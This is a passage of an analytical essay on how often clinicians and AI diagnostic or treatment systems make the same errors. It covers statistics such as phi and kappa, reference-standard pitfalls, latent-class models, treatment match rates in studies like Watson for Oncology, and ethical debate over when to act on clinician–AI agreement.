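(853 × 150 − 359 × 146) ÷ √(999 × 509 × 1,212 × 296) = 0.18

The clinicians studied by Wies and colleagues were right in 70% of the diagnoses where the classifier was right, but in only 49% of those where it was wrong. If the clinicians' errors had been independent of the classifier's, the two percentages would have been about the same. Wies and colleagues state that the two parties' correctness is independent because the clinicians gave their first diagnoses without AI advice, but this establishes only procedural independence.

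The classifier had not influenced the clinicians, so the overlap must have another cause. Both worked only from the same photograph, and some moles probably look misleading to everyone. Dermatologists had also marked the features that the classifier was trained to detect, but they knew the biopsy results when they did this, so the classifier was less likely to learn their misdiagnoses.

The figure of 0.18 is less precise than it would be if all 1,508 diagnoses were of different images. About eight clinicians judged each of the 196 images, so the classifier's 296 errors come from only about 38 images. If we cautiously count each image as a single observation, the margin of error on phi is about ±0.14 instead of ±0.05.

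Pooling the clinicians also conceals differences between them. Wies and colleagues give separate counts for the 15 clinicians who did best and the 20 who did worst:

| | Best 15 | Worst 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians right | 87% | 47% |
| Both wrong, actual | 13 | 41 |
| Both wrong, if independent | 5 | 35 |
| Phi | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Agreements that were right | 92% | 72% |
| Agreements that would be right, if independent | 97% | 74% |

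The best clinicians' errors overlapped most with the classifier's, probably because good dermatologists rarely fail on easy images. Most of their errors are therefore on hard ones, where the classifier is also more likely to be wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that AI models' errors were more correlated when the models were more accurate. The melanoma evidence is weak, though, because Wies and colleagues ranked the clinicians by their results on these same images, so some of the best may have had easier images. There were also only 13 shared errors.

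The published counts also do not separate melanomas from harmless moles. If clinicians and classifier both did much worse on melanomas, mixing the two groups would make their errors overlap, just as mixing easy and hard patients does. The difference would have to be large to explain the whole overlap. It would be enough, for example, if the clinicians missed 54% of melanomas and misjudged 14% of harmless moles, while the classifier missed 36% and misjudged 3%.

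Without this split, a doctor can't tell which kind of agreement to trust. Suppose 120 of the 150 shared errors were missed melanomas and 30 were false alarms, and 400 of the 853 correct agreements were on melanomas. Agreement on "melanoma" would be right 93% of the time, but agreement on "harmless" only 79%. If most of the shared errors were false alarms instead, the figures would be roughly reversed. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) shows that the difference can matter even more in a larger group. If the members' errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that a case is good.

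In any case, the 85.0% should not be applied to an ordinary clinic. Half of the images showed melanomas, whereas most moles that patients bring to a doctor are harmless. A doctor had also thought each harmless mole in the images worth a biopsy, so they were probably harder to judge than most.

### Choosing a statistic

The rate at which clinicians and an AI agree doesn't measure shared error, because accurate judges agree often whether or not they share errors. The doctor and the AI in the invented embolism group agree 81% of the time with independent errors, while the clinicians and the melanoma classifier agreed only 67% of the time. Hospitals may still want to report only the agreement rate, since it requires no reference standard.

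*Cohen's kappa* is a common attempt to correct for chance agreement. It is

(actual agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement depends on how often each party gives each answer. In the embolism example, the doctor suspects a clot in 17% of patients and the AI flags 17.5%, so two people who gave answers at random in those proportions would agree 71% of the time. The actual figure is 81%, which gives a kappa of 0.33. This is well above zero because the doctor and the AI both respond to the presence of a clot. Kappa calculated on diagnoses therefore can't show whether errors are independent.

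Kappa becomes more useful if we calculate it on whether each answer was right or wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses this version, called *error consistency*, to compare people with image classifiers. The expected agreement is then how often two parties with their accuracies would both be right or both be wrong by chance. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that this kappa is a rescaled covariance, so it is zero when the errors are independent.

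For the melanoma counts, it is 0.17, almost the same as phi. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and computer vision models on non-medical images. In the visual task in *More Accurate, Less Human*, pairs of people averaged 0.49, with individual pairs ranging from 0.15 to 0.81. These tasks are too different from diagnosis to set a standard for hospitals, but the results suggest that 0.17 is not unusually high.

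Accuracy limits the values these statistics can take, as it does for the covariance terms. The classifier made only 296 errors, so phi could not have exceeded 0.69. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) therefore also reports the correlation as a fraction of its maximum. For the melanoma classifier that fraction is about a quarter. Accuracy alone does not determine how often two parties are both wrong. In the paper's example, one party is wrong 10% of the time and the other 5%. Both will be wrong in 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, and in 5% if the more accurate party's errors are all among the other's.

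No single number is enough, because the measures can rank two pairs differently:

| | Amoei and colleagues' example | Melanoma classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong (double-fault rate) | 1.5% | 9.9% |
| Compared with independence | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Phi | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Agreements that are wrong | 1.7% | 15.0% |

The melanoma classifier does better on the second row and worse on the other three. The double-fault rate measures how often patients are exposed to a shared mistake, while phi measures how strongly the errors are related. When the AI agrees with her, a doctor needs the last row, as long as the hospital calculates it separately for each answer the two might agree on.

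### When both are wrong but disagree

The last row of that table counts every shared error as a false confirmation, which is right only when there are two possible answers. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared doctors with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have overtaken, on 40 cases. It counted a group of doctors as right about a case if more than half of them were. Before they had help from the model, the senior doctors as a group were right about 23 cases. The model was right about 36, including all of those 23, so the senior doctors also missed all four cases that the model missed.

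If the errors had been independent, we would expect 1.7 shared misses, and all four would have coincided less than 3% of the time. But how strongly an agreement counts as evidence depends on whether the wrong diagnoses matched. If the senior doctors and the model gave the same wrong diagnosis in all four cases, they agreed 27 times and were right in 23 of them, or 85%, which is lower than the model's own 90%. If their wrong diagnoses always differed, every agreement was right, and the four shared misses appeared as disagreements.

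So for open questions, the audit needs a fifth count, the number of cases where the clinician and the AI gave the same wrong answer. If this happened in 5 of the 15 shared errors in Amoei and colleagues' example, 5 of 850 agreements would be wrong, or 0.6%. The other ten patients would each have two different wrong diagnoses, and a colleague who only chose between them would get all ten wrong.

The count also needs a baseline. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* notes that on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, two mistaken models choosing at random would give the same wrong answer a third of the time. An open medical question has no such simple baseline, because only a few wrong diagnoses are tempting.

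It can also be hard to tell whether two diagnoses match. Zöller and colleagues converted free-text answers into codes from a standard medical vocabulary. Exact wording matched a code for 84% of the doctors' diagnoses and 78% of the models', and a language-processing program chose the closest code for the rest. About a third of their cases had more than one correct answer, so a doctor and a model could both be right without agreeing. A hospital should decide in advance whether answers such as "pulmonary embolism" and "blood clot" count as the same.

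### When the reference standard is wrong

Every count in the audit depends on the reference standard. If the standard is wrong about a case in the same way as the clinician and the AI, the audit counts both as correct.

This is a serious problem in dentistry. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that detect inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 33 of them, the reference standard was a person's reading of the same image the AI received, and in one other, the reviewers could not determine the standard. Only six used an independent standard suited to detecting current disease.

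X-rays often miss this disease. In a study of human cadavers, a single digital X-ray revealed 27% of the disease that microscopy confirmed, compared with 89% for a three-dimensional scan. Suppose a dentist and an AI examine X-rays of 100 diseased teeth and both detect only the 27 that the images reveal, so they share 73 errors. If a panel of experts then sets the reference standard from the same X-rays, it will call those 73 teeth healthy, and the audit will find no shared errors. Hiding the AI's output from the panel would not help, because the mistake comes from the images.

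Alkhattab and Bokhary give an example of how much reported accuracy can vary. One commercial system detected 92.3% of diseased teeth when judged against two people's readings of the same X-rays. Judged against a three-dimensional scan that two specialists interpreted without seeing the AI's output, the same family of systems detected 47.9%, and clinicians detected 65.3%. The two studies also differed in other ways, so the difference in reference standards may not explain the whole gap.

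Some studies are more obviously circular. The commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticises a study of animal X-rays that treated the majority opinion as the truth and counted the AI's output as one of the votes.

Random mistakes in the reference standard have the opposite effect, because they make the audit count shared errors that never happened. Suppose the clinicians and the model in Amoei and colleagues' example had independent errors, but the reference standard was wrong in a random 2% of the 1,000 cases. In about 17 of those 20 cases, the clinician and the model would both be right, and the audit would score both as wrong. It would report about 24 shared errors, when only 10 would be expected by chance from the measured error rates. That ratio of 2.3 would be higher than the 2.1 in the original example, even though the true errors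 overlapped no more than chance.

Before rejecting a system, a hospital should therefore have someone re-examine every apparent shared error, using evidence that neither the clinician nor the system had. It should also check a random sample of the apparent shared successes, since re-examining only the errors can only lower the measured overlap.

### Estimating errors without a reference standard

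For some diseases no good reference standard exists, and for others it is too expensive or risky to use on everyone. Statisticians then sometimes use a *latent-class model*, which treats each patient's true condition as unknown and estimates it from the pattern of several imperfect tests. With three tests, for example, the probability that a patient tests positive, negative and positive is

π × Se1 × (1 − Se2) × Se3 + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp1) × Sp2 × (1 − Sp3)

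where π is the share of patients with the disease, and Se and Sp are each test's sensitivity and specificity. The first part covers patients with the disease and the second part those without it. A computer looks for values that best reproduce how often each pattern occurs.

Judgements from a doctor and an AI alone are not enough to estimate the model's five unknowns. Two yes-or-no judgements produce four patterns whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data supply only three independent numbers. Three tests supply seven numbers for seven unknowns, which leaves nothing with which to check the model. Four tests supply fifteen numbers for nine unknowns.

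The greater difficulty is that the formula multiplies the tests' probabilities together within each group of patients, which assumes that their errors are independent. A hospital that uses it to find out whether a doctor and an AI share errors has therefore already assumed that they don't. Gorbett and colleagues point out that methods for inferring error rates from agreement fail when errors are shared. If the doctor and the AI often make the same mistake, the model counts their agreement as evidence that both are accurate.

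In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) tested whether standard checks would catch related errors between tests. They simulated 504,000 sets of results from four tests, of which only the first two had related errors, and then fitted a model that assumed independence. The model typically overestimated the sensitivity of the two related tests by about 9 percentage points. The most sensitive check identified the right pair only 12% of the time and wrongly identified the other two tests 65% of the time.

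In one of their examples, all four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, so any two with independent errors agreed on 82% of patients. Shared errors raised the first pair's agreement to 87%. The model nearly matched that figure by overestimating the accuracy of those two tests, but it then predicted only 79% agreement for the other pair, which actually agreed on 82%. The mismatch therefore appeared in the pair whose errors were independent. In a hospital, such a model could overestimate the accuracy of a doctor and an AI and make a sound blood test look unreliable. The checks did work in some settings, mainly when the other two tests were much more accurate than the pair with shared errors.

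Latent-class models can allow for related errors. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) describe versions in which an unknown characteristic of the patient, such as the severity of the disease, makes several tests more or less likely to detect it. Another infection might also cause several false alarms in a patient without the disease. In their simulations, allowing for related errors reduced precision only slightly, so they recommend doing so even when researchers are unsure whether the errors are related. They also found that wrongly assuming one imperfect test was perfect caused substantial bias.

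It is sometimes reasonable to assume that errors are independent. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* compared several ways of identifying a genetic variant and found no convincing evidence of related errors. But independence is much more plausible for laboratory methods that fail for separate technical reasons than for a doctor and an AI who assess the same breathless patient. Even Keddie and colleagues' simulations included one test that worked differently from the others and had unrelated errors. A hospital would need a similar test, and if it had one that good, it could often use it as the reference standard for at least some patients.

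That is usually the better plan. *Latent Class Analysis*, a study of methods for diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, found that estimates from a few tests and a couple of hundred patients could be severely biased. Having a reference standard for even 20% of patients helped. Alkhattab and Bokhary likewise recommend checking a subsample and correcting the results statistically.

For embolism, the hospital already scans most patients whom the doctor or the AI suspects of having a clot. The shared misses are among the patients whom both have cleared, so the random sample has to include those patients. In the partly shared version of the invented group, the doctor and the AI both clear 765 patients, of whom 9 have a clot. Scanning a random fifth of them would find about two clots, which the hospital would multiply by five to estimate the total. But about one time in seven it would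 find none, wrongly suggesting that the doctor and the AI never miss the same clot. Scans also expose people to radiation and dye for little personal benefit. Following all 765 patients for a few months might therefore be a better way to find the shared misses, although it would not catch clots that never caused further trouble.

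## When the agreement is about treatment

A scan can usually show whether a patient has a clot, but no test shows so directly whether she should take blood thinners. If she takes them, nobody finds out how she would have done without them. Besides a diagnosis, a treatment recommendation needs a forecast of how the treatment would help and harm her, and a judgement about which of those outcomes matter most to her.

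A clinician and an AI system can differ on any of these and still recommend the same treatment. Suppose a doctor estimates a 60% chance of a clot and, because she worries about bleeding, treats only patients above 30%. The AI's estimate is 12%, and its developers have set it to recommend treatment above 10%. Both recommend blood thinners. A colleague who hears only that they agree might take this as support for the diagnosis, even though the AI's estimate means the patient probably has no clot.

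### The same dose for different reasons

In Pozzi and colleagues' case of the small clot, an imaginary AI system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while Dr Parker would rather watch and wait. The patient is 75 and has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut, and guidelines don't settle whether such a clot needs treatment in someone who bleeds easily. Pozzi and colleagues trace such disagreements to the evidence each party uses, the weight each gives it, and the values each applies. The same differences can lie behind an agreement, as they might if Dr Parker had also recommended the full dose.

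Dr Parker and PE-TER might have used different evidence. PE-TER works mainly from the scan, whereas she has seen the patient, who may look more ill than such a small clot would explain. Their evidence is compatible, so their agreement gives her plan some support, much as it would for a diagnosis.

Dr Parker and PE-TER might instead have weighed the same evidence differently. Pozzi and colleagues suppose that PE-TER compares the patient with others who were stable and generally healthy, and who did best on a full dose. The comparison is odd for a 75-year-old with kidney disease and a previous bleed, both of which make bleeding on blood thinners more likely. Dr Parker might take the earlier bleed seriously and still judge the clot to be the greater danger. Their agreement would then not reassure her about the risk of bleeding, because PE-TER's forecast comes from patients who were less likely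 to bleed.

Values are harder to check. Pozzi and colleagues observe that PE-TER and Dr Parker could both be cautious and still recommend opposite things, since one guards against the clot and the other against bleeding. Different priorities can also lead to the same dose. PE-TER's developers might have designed it to minimise deaths, while Dr Parker chooses the full dose because she believes the patient dreads another attack of breathlessness. If the patient says she fears another bleed far more, Dr Parker no longer has a reason to recommend the full dose. PE-TER will still recommend it, but that is no reason to press it on the patient, because the system has no information about what she wants.

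Some reasons for a treatment decision have nothing to do with the patient's body or wishes. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma mention that a decision about intensive care may depend partly on whether a bed is available. A doctor and an AI might both advise against admission, the AI because of the prognosis and the doctor because the unit is full. If a bed becomes free, they no longer agree, although the patient's condition is the same.

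### Pneumonia or a urinary infection

An 80-year-old man arrives with a fever and sudden confusion. The doctor wants to give antibiotics for pneumonia. The AI also recommends antibiotics, but for a urinary infection. Suppose the chance of pneumonia is 50%, the chance of a urinary infection is 40%, and he can't have both (real patients sometimes do). There is then a 90% chance that he has one of them. If both require an antibiotic, the case for giving him one is strong, even though neither diagnosis is more than 50% likely.

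The doctor has to choose a specific antibiotic. Nitrofurantoin, a common drug for bladder infections, collects in the urine and does little for the lungs, so at best it has a 40% chance of being the right drug. A drug that treats only pneumonia has a 50% chance. A drug that covers both has a 90% chance, but broad antibiotics do more to encourage resistant bacteria. The dose, the length of the course and the choice between a chest X-ray and a urine culture as the next test also depend on the diagnosis. The patient also has a 10% chance of having neither illness, and a doctor who thinks two opinions have confirmed an infection may be slow to look for anything else.

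If the clinician hears only that the AI also recommends antibiotics, she will probably feel surer that the patient has pneumonia. But the AI's output favours a diagnosis that excludes pneumonia, so if the system is at all reliable, its output should make her less sure.

Two separate opinions are also not enough to justify the 90% figure. Suppose the doctor puts the probability of pneumonia at 50% and of a urinary infection at 10%, while the AI puts them at 20% and 40%. Each then sees only a 60% chance that antibiotics are needed, and the average is also 60%. Adding the doctor's 50% to the AI's 40% takes the higher estimate for each diagnosis and ignores the lower one. The sum is valid only if someone has weighed all the evidence and reached both figures together.

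The doctor can test a shared recommendation by asking whether it would still hold if either reason turned out to be wrong. If a scan rules out pneumonia, the chance of a urinary infection rises to 80% (40 ÷ 50), so the man should still have an antibiotic. If a urine culture rules out the urinary infection, the chance of pneumonia rises to 83% (50 ÷ 60), and he should still have one. But nitrofurantoin would no longer be the right prescription if the urinary infection were ruled out. The broad drug would still work in either case, but a narrower one would probably be better. The doctor should therefore apply the test to the exact prescription, including the drug and the dose.

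A clinician can also lose a reason for treatment without learning that the diagnosis is false. For example, she might discover that the AI's output came from another patient's urine sample. Her patient could still have a urinary infection, but she no longer has the AI's reason for suspecting one. On her own estimates, support for antibiotics would then be 60%.

A plan can be sensible and still fail the test on both sides. In one version of the PE-TER case, Dr Parker considers the system's recommendation and chooses a short course of blood thinners to balance the dangers of the clot and of bleeding. She should stop the drug if a second radiologist finds no clot, and she should probably give the full dose if the bleeding history turns out to belong to someone else. Failing the test shows her which facts the plan depends on.

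Judges often agree on a verdict for different reasons. One may protect a speaker because free debate serves democracy, and another because people have a right to express themselves. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended such agreements because they let people with deep differences of principle decide cases together. His defence applies fairly well to a doctor and an AI system that apply different values, as long as the patient accepts the result. It is less convincing for the man with the fever, because the doctor and the AI disagree about whether he has pneumonia, which is a question of fact, and one of them must be wrong. A verdict can also end a case, but somebody may have to change the man's treatment if he still has a fever on the third day.

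### Matching the doctors as proof of good advice

Researchers often test a treatment system by counting how frequently its recommendations match doctors' choices. The best-known example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments using American guidelines and published research. According to Fierce Biotech's *Study*, Watson matched a tumour board (specialists who meet to plan cancer treatment) in 90% of 638 breast cancer cases. The same article gives a rate of 80% for cancers that had not spread and 45% for those that had. An overall rate can't be higher than the rates in both of its subgroups, so these figures must count matches in different ways.

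The agreement rate depends heavily on what counts as a match. Watson labelled some treatments "recommended" and others "for consideration". Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients and counted a match if the doctors' choice had either label, which gave Watson more chances to match than a system that names only one treatment would have.

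An IBM executive told Fierce Biotech that the study was not designed to show whether the doctors or the machine were right, but that the 90% figure validated the system as useful. However, a study that can't show who was right also can't show that the matching advice was good.

Watson's results also varied by country. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* lists match rates for breast cancer of 93% in India, 79% in China and 70% in one group of patients in Thailand. It attributes much of the variation to regional guidelines, and the cost of treatment was the main reason for disagreement in China. A doctor who decides against a drug her patient can't afford hasn't made a mistake, and Watson may not have made one by recommending it. So the match rate partly measured how closely each hospital's practice resembled American practice.

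Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, studied 313 pairs of treatments, one given by doctors at a Bangkok hospital and the other recommended by Watson. The treatments differed in 147 pairs, and a panel of the hospital's oncologists rated these without knowing which treatment was Watson's. The panel rejected Watson's treatment in 75 of these pairs and the doctors' in 47. Both counts include 28 pairs in which it rejected both treatments.

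The other 166 pairs were identical, and Suwanvecho and colleagues counted them as successes without showing them to the panel. These were probably easier cases on average. But the panel had rejected about a third of the doctors' treatments it saw, so it seems unsafe to assume it would have accepted all the identical ones. For one patient with rectal cancer, the doctors and Watson both proposed fluorouracil and radiation, in slightly different combinations, and the panel rejected both as out of date. If the two proposals had matched exactly, the study would have counted them as acceptable.

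The panel rated a treatment "acceptable" if it followed the hospital's own practice, sometimes taking cost into account. Its ratings can show where Watson departed from that practice, but not whether the practice was right for patients.

### Recent studies of language models

Many studies of language models still use a tumour board's decisions as the standard. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (2026) reports that models matched the board in roughly 60% to 70% of cases of liver, pancreas and bile duct cancer. The board had chosen chemotherapy for 77 of the 107 patients, so a program that always recommended chemotherapy would have matched it in 72% of cases.

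The agreement rate also depends on how finely researchers describe the treatment. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (2026) compared a small model called Gemma with a tumor board on 17 patients with head and neck cancer. In 94% of cases, Gemma agreed with the board on whether to aim for a cure, but they agreed on the first treatment to give in only 35%. The specialists saw advice from Gemma and a second model after making their own decisions. For one patient, the advice substantially improved their plan by pointing out an examination that nobody had done.

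A low match rate may reflect a difference in values. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* (2026) found that one of two models matched the board well, while the other was more cautious and matched it less often. The more cautious model may have given more weight to harm, and a match rate can't show whether it gave too much.

Expert ratings can show who had the better plan when a doctor and an AI differ, whereas a simple match rate counts every difference against the AI. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, studied 461 online urgent-care visits. The doctor's diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals all matched the AI's in 56.8% of them. Experienced physicians rated both plans and preferred the AI's in 20.8% of visits and the doctor's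 in 11.3%. The AI was better at following guidelines and ordering tests, while the doctors were better at adjusting when a patient's story changed during the call.

However, the raters could tell which plan was the AI's, and employees of K Health, which makes the system and paid for the study, took part in the rating. The AI probably also had an advantage because the raters judged plans largely by guidelines, and the system contains rules based on guidelines.

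Raters in Zeltzer and colleagues' study judged the doctor's plan inadequate or potentially harmful in 20.7% of visits and the AI's in 13.9%. Both plans failed in 5.4% of visits, compared with the roughly 2.9% expected if the failures were unrelated. These figures include visits where the two plans differed, so they don't show how often the doctor and the AI agreed on a bad plan. Zeltzer and colleagues had raters assess only 85 of the 262 visits where the plans matched, because they thought matches needed less checking.

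*Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used patient survival as its standard, which is better than anyone's opinion. Three language models, all now well out of date, chose treatments based on the records of 13,614 Koreans with liver cancer. Their choices matched the treatments the patients had received between 27% and 33% of the time. Among patients with early cancer, those whose treatment matched ChatGPT's choice died at a rate 26% lower than the others, after adjustment for other recorded differences. Among those with advanced cancer, the matched patients died at a rate 65% higher.

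Agreement was associated with longer survival in early cancer and shorter survival in advanced cancer, but these differences probably come from which patients got which treatment and are weak evidence about the value of agreement itself. In early cancer the models often recommended surgery, which doctors tended to avoid when a patient's liver was weak, so the patients whose treatment matched the recommendation had healthier livers. In advanced cancer the models mostly recommended drugs or comfort care. Doctors gave these to the sickest patients and tried more aggressive treatment on the rest, so 62% of the matched patients had cancer outside the liver, against 24% of the others. Yang and colleagues adjusted for what the registry recorded, but it had no details of where the tumours were or what patients wanted. Within a single treatment, matched patients did not consistently live longer than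 was usual for that treatment.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest how a match on treatment could be informative because the grounds differ. The doctors' choices followed liver function more closely, while the models' choices followed the size and number of the tumours. Surgery makes sense only if the surgeon can remove the tumour and the liver can withstand the operation. If the doctor has assessed the liver correctly and the model has assessed the tumour correctly, a match on surgery covers both conditions. But these patterns only hint at the reasons behind the choices, since nobody altered a patient's record to see whether the recommendation changed.

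Agreement can rise without a similar gain in accuracy. Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, asked ten lung cancer specialists and ten other doctors to predict whether immunotherapy had controlled real patients' cancers, first alone and then with an AI tool's prediction. The study tested only the forecast of benefit. With the tool, agreement between the specialists and the other doctors rose from a kappa of 0.11 to 0.48, but accuracy rose only from 57% to 65%. The doctors followed 74.5% of the tool's correct suggestions, and the specialists followed 72.2% of its wrong ones. A hospital that measured only agreement would have overestimated how much the tool helped.

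### The case for counting matches

The essay *On Agreeing with AI* argues that agreement with clinicians is the wrong target, because patients' recovery is what matters and a test that rewards agreement will favour the tools that add least. It also questions whether clinicians can serve as a fixed standard, describing a study in which eleven intensive-care consultants rated how ill the same 60 patients were and reached only fair agreement (a kappa of 0.38).

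The essay is right about what a high match rate can prove, but it underestimates what a low one can show. Suppose each patient has one best treatment and doctors choose it 80% of the time. A perfect system would match the doctors 80% of the time, while a system that copied them would match 100% of the time but be right for only 80% of patients. So above a certain point, a higher match rate doesn't indicate a better system. But a system that matched the doctors only 30% of the time could be right for at most half of the patients: the 30% where it matched the doctors, if they were right every time, plus the 20% the doctors got wrong.

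A very low match rate is therefore a good reason to look for a gross fault in the system, such as confusing units or ignoring kidney function. It doesn't prove there is one, because many patients have more than one good option. In the Bangkok study, the panel rated 21 pairs of different treatments as equally acceptable. The Korean match rates of around 30% need an explanation, but it could be that the doctors had information the models lacked.

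Matches also show that a system follows accepted practice, which has some value because accepted treatments are usually ones that a hospital can supply and whose side effects its staff know how to manage. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (2026) found that a general model with access to guidelines matched a tumour board more often than a specialised medical model without them. The models differed in other ways too, but we would expect this result if a match rate partly measures familiarity with the guidelines the board follows. The match rate is therefore a reasonable check on whether a system knows the guidelines, though the system and the board will both be wrong where the guidelines are wrong.

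Counting matches is also faster than measuring survival, which can take years. In Utah, an AI chatbot called Doctronic renews prescriptions online. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that doctors review every renewal during the first phase, and that the company expects to drop this review soon. The review could catch a dangerous renewal before it reaches a patient, which a study of outcomes could not do. But most refill requests are probably harmless. If doctors would refuse 2 in 100, a program that approved everything would match them 98% of the time. Before the review ends, the state should find out how often the chatbot refuses the requests that doctors would refuse.

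## Deciding whether to act on an agreement or check further

Most hospitals don't have enough doctors to review every decision on which a clinician and an AI system agree, so they need to know which agreements are safe to act on without further review. Ethicists have argued about this since 2021, but mostly while discussing what to do when the clinician and the AI disagree.

### The rule of disagreement and the replies to it

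Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a *rule of disagreement*. If the AI's diagnosis contradicts the doctor's, she must ask another physician for a second opinion. If the AI confirms her diagnosis, she may go ahead.

Kempt and Nagel's argument is mainly about responsibility. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or both see that they need more evidence. An AI system can't take part in such an exchange, so when it disagrees with a doctor, she would have to adopt a diagnosis she can't justify or reject one she can't refute. They compare the system to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before explaining it. The surviving doctor shouldn't simply adopt that diagnosis, and the sensible course is to ask somebody else. When the AI system's diagnosis matches the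 doctor's, she has no conflict to settle and remains responsible for a diagnosis she reached on her own grounds.

The rule also directs doctors' time to where most of the errors are. In the two-answer version of Amoei and colleagues' imaginary audit, either the clinician or the AI is wrong in each of the 140 disagreements, while only 15 of the 860 agreed answers, or one in 57, are wrong. If the second physician always settled disagreements correctly, the rule would cut the clinicians' errors from 95 to 15 but would require 140 extra opinions.

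Kempt and Nagel accept that their rule has drawbacks. The doctor still has to make the first diagnosis, so the AI saves her little time, and the rule is no help where there are no doctors. She may also come to rely on the system too much. Kempt and Nagel acknowledge in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* that a doctor could consult the system first and then fit her own diagnosis to its output. They suggest a system that responds only after she has answered. But the rule gives her a motive to look first, since a match saves her from having to find a colleague.

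Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, reply that agreement needs justifying too. Two doctors may reach the same conclusion by different rules of thumb, or by coincidence, and they find this out only by exchanging reasons. A doctor who treats an AI's output as confirmation should therefore be able to explain why it confirms anything, which the doctor in the note version of the embolism case couldn't do. Jongsma and Sand conclude that if a disagreement with an AI calls for another physician, so does an agreement. Diagnosis would then take longer than it did without the AI, instead of bringing the expected gains in efficiency.

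This seems closer to an argument against the rule than a proposal that a second doctor should review every case. Jongsma and Sand present the lost time as a reason to reject the rule, then recommend more understandable systems and better training for doctors.

Agreement needs a justification, but it need not be the same one that disagreement needs. Suppose an audit has shown that 98% of agreed answers are right, and tests have shown that the system's output doesn't depend on the doctor's opinion. The doctor then has a good reason to act on most agreements without asking a colleague to see the patient.

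Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, think the rule of disagreement overlooks false confirmation. A disagreement at least prompts somebody to look again, whereas a false confirmation makes that less likely. In the full text, reprinted in Rosenbacke's thesis, *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), they call the rule "clinically hazardous". They also consider it impractical to consult a second doctor on every case. Whether or not the AI agreed, they would have the doctor decide whether to consult one based on how uncertain the diagnosis is, how much is at stake and whether the patient asks.

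They estimate that false confirmations make up between 5% and 30% of joint decisions. The 30% figure must describe very hard tasks or heavily overlapping errors, because if their errors were independent, a doctor and an AI would each have to be wrong about 55% of the time to reach it. But such estimates can also be too low. In a comment on the melanoma study that the thesis also reprints, Rosenbacke and two co-authors multiplied the classifier's error rate by the clinicians' and got 6.6%. The actual counts in Wies and colleagues' reply give 9.9%, because the errors were not independent.

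The thesis also reports an experiment in which eleven physicians diagnosed recurrent ear infections in children, with and without an AI. False confirmations accounted for more than two-thirds of all errors. That share can be high because doctors are good at settling disagreements with the AI. If they settled every disagreement correctly, all the remaining errors would be false confirmations. A hospital should therefore pay more attention to the number of false confirmations than to their share of errors.

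Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard protocol for handling disagreements because the two parties may both be right on different grounds or both be wrong. The same reason applies to agreements. In their case of the small clot, finding a second physician could delay treatment for a condition that kills up to 30% of untreated patients, and the second physician might recommend a third treatment. They point out that the doctor has other options, such as repeating a test, collecting more evidence, adjusting the dose or referring the patient to a specialist. A doctor can also use any of these to check an agreement.

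The drawback is that a doctor on a night shift has to decide what to do each time, and she is least likely to see a need to check when the AI has just agreed with her. Pozzi and colleagues also argue that nobody should respond differently to agreement and disagreement without first knowing who is right. That seems too strict. If the hospital knows that one agreement in 57 is wrong and that every disagreement contains an error, it has good reason to treat them differently, even though it doesn't know who is right about any particular patient.

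### What clinicians do after the AI agrees

Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, tested how agreement affects doctors' confidence. Twelve dermatologists each classified 100 images as melanoma or a harmless mole. They later saw the images again, along with their earlier answers, a neural network's diagnoses and its confidence in each. The network is now old, dating from 2019.

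| | Dermatologists' confidence before | Dermatologists' confidence after | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agreements | 67.0% | 79.1% | |
| Both right | 67.9% | 80.3% | 74.5% |
| Both wrong | 62.3% | 69.8% | 35.8% |

When the network disagreed, the dermatologists' confidence fell from 61.7% to 44.3%, and they changed their answers 43% of the time. They almost never changed an answer the network agreed with, whether or not the answer was correct.

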